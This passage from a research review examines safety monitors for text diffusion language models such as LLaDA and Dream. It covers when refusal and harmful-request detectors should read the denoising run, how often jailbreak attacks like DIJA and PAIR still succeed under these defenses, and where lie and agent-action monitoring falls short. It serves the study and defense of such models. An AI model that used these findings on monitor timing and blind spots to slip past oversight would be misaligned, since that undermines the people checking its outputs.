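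The check runs at the end of the first block as a compromise between detecting harmful requests and repairing the answer. The activations resembled those for harmful requests only weakly at the start of the block, but strongly by its later steps. Waiting longer made the repair less effective. When the check ran a quarter of the way through generation, 59 percent of DIJA attacks succeeded, compared with 76 percent when it ran at the end. The paper attributes this test to Dream, but the figures probably come from LLaDA, because undefended Dream gave unsafe answers to only about 36 percent of these attacks, while undefended LLaDA did so for 78 percent. If so, repairing the answer at the end achieved almost nothing. The rest of the answer may have kept the regenerated block from changing much, as old rationales kept LLaDA from changing its answer in the reset experiments.

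The detector had an AUROC of 0.988 on LLaDA and 0.992 on Dream, yet most DIJA attacks on LLaDA still succeeded. Either the detector misses many of these attacks or the regenerated answers are often still unsafe. The repair depends on removing most of the request. In the main tests, averaged over two judges, 63 percent of attacks on LLaDA succeeded with the full system, compared with 82 percent when the system left the prompt intact. This makes false alarms a problem, because a user with a harmless request would get an answer to a question that the model had partly rewritten.

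Checking after every block reduced the success rate from 59 to 53 percent and raised the extra computation from about 20 to 39 percent. On Dream, the system barely helped, lowering the average success rate over three attacks on JailbreakBench from 18.5 to 17.3 percent.

### False answers, lies and agent actions

Several detectors look for hallucinations (false or unsupported answers) rather than refusals. *DynHD* (2026) tracks the network's uncertainty over the whole denoising run and argues that selecting a few key steps can miss important changes. *DeMTS* (2026) also uses the uncertainty at every position and every step. Because both need the whole run, they judge finished answers. *TRE* (2026) proposes a method that needs no training, arguing that trained detectors often generalize poorly and add delay.

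Detecting a lie differs from detecting a hallucination. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and takes the model's belief to be what it consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. The paper tested detectors on four ordinary language models. Its chosen detector ranked lies better than a standard probe at the same depth on all four, but both were close to chance on one of them, Qwen.

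A search in December 2026 found no text diffusion model tested with a deception monitor or with a monitor that predicts an agent's actions, such as running a command without permission. In experiments on short answers, LLaDA and Dream committed to an option letter almost immediately when a position was reserved for it. A command also has a short, fixed format, so a model might commit to it just as early, leaving a monitor very little to read beforehand.

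### How to judge a proposed monitoring point

Before building a monitor that reads a particular step, a designer can put four questions to it:

1. **Is the feature readable there beyond the prompt?** The monitor's score should separate different outcomes of the same prompt.
2. **Is it settled?** Reruns from that step should nearly always end the same way.
3. **Can it still be changed?** Test the repair that the system would actually use. If it works at the very start but fails at the chosen step, the monitor is too late for it.
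4. **Does the point survive a new commitment policy or fewer steps?** Repeat the first three tests with another filling order, another block length and half as many steps, without retraining the monitor.

For refusals, published work answers only some of these questions:

| Where the monitor reads | Readable beyond the prompt? | Settled? | Can still be changed? | Other policies and fewer steps? |
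|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step, end-of-text probability | No, in a masked model | Untested | Yes, by stopping | The policy can't affect it |
| First eight steps, refusal words | Untested | Untested | Yes, by committing a refusal word | Untested |
| End of the first block, activations | Untested | Untested | Sometimes | Untested |
| Whole run, D²-Monitor | Untested | The run is over | Only by withholding the answer | Tested for prompt labels |

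The first question can be answered with little effort and no harmful text. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Dream refused about a third of the harmless questions in XSTest, so it probably refuses some of those questions on some runs and answers them on others. With the decoder sampling words at random, a designer could select those questions, as in the same-prompt test for image monitors. A score based on refusal words at step 8 would have to separate the refusals from the answers to the same question. At step 1, the score would certainly fail in LLaDA or Dream.

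Rerunning the same prompts from saved states at step 8 would answer the second question. If the reruns split evenly between refusals and answers, a later reading would be better. The interventions by Wang and colleagues show that adding "sorry" changes what happens, but they don't replace this test because they don't show how often the model would have refused without it.

How late a monitor can act depends on how it intervenes. Committing a single refusal word helps little after about step 8 in the base models, but masking part of the answer and most of the prompt a quarter of the way through generation still prevents some unsafe answers. A monitor that only withholds the finished answer can wait until the last step to read the text, if the user hasn't seen any of it by then.

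On the fourth question, the evidence for harmful requests is encouraging. Liu and colleagues trained D²-Monitor on runs of 32 steps and tested it on runs of 16 to 128 steps and under three commitment policies. It outperformed the other probes in every test. Jeung and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with five filling orders. The models stayed much safer than the originals under most attacks, but the benefit varied. The PAIR attack succeeded against LLaDA 9 percent of the time with right-to-left decoding and 23 percent with left-to-right decoding.

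A rule tied to step numbers is more fragile, because a shorter run commits more tokens per step. RAEC waits for three steps in a row. If a 128-token answer took only 16 steps, the decoder would commit 16 tokens before RAEC could first act, which is more than the number of opening positions where a refusal usually appears. A designer should therefore express the monitoring point as a number of committed tokens and measure it again whenever the decoder changes.
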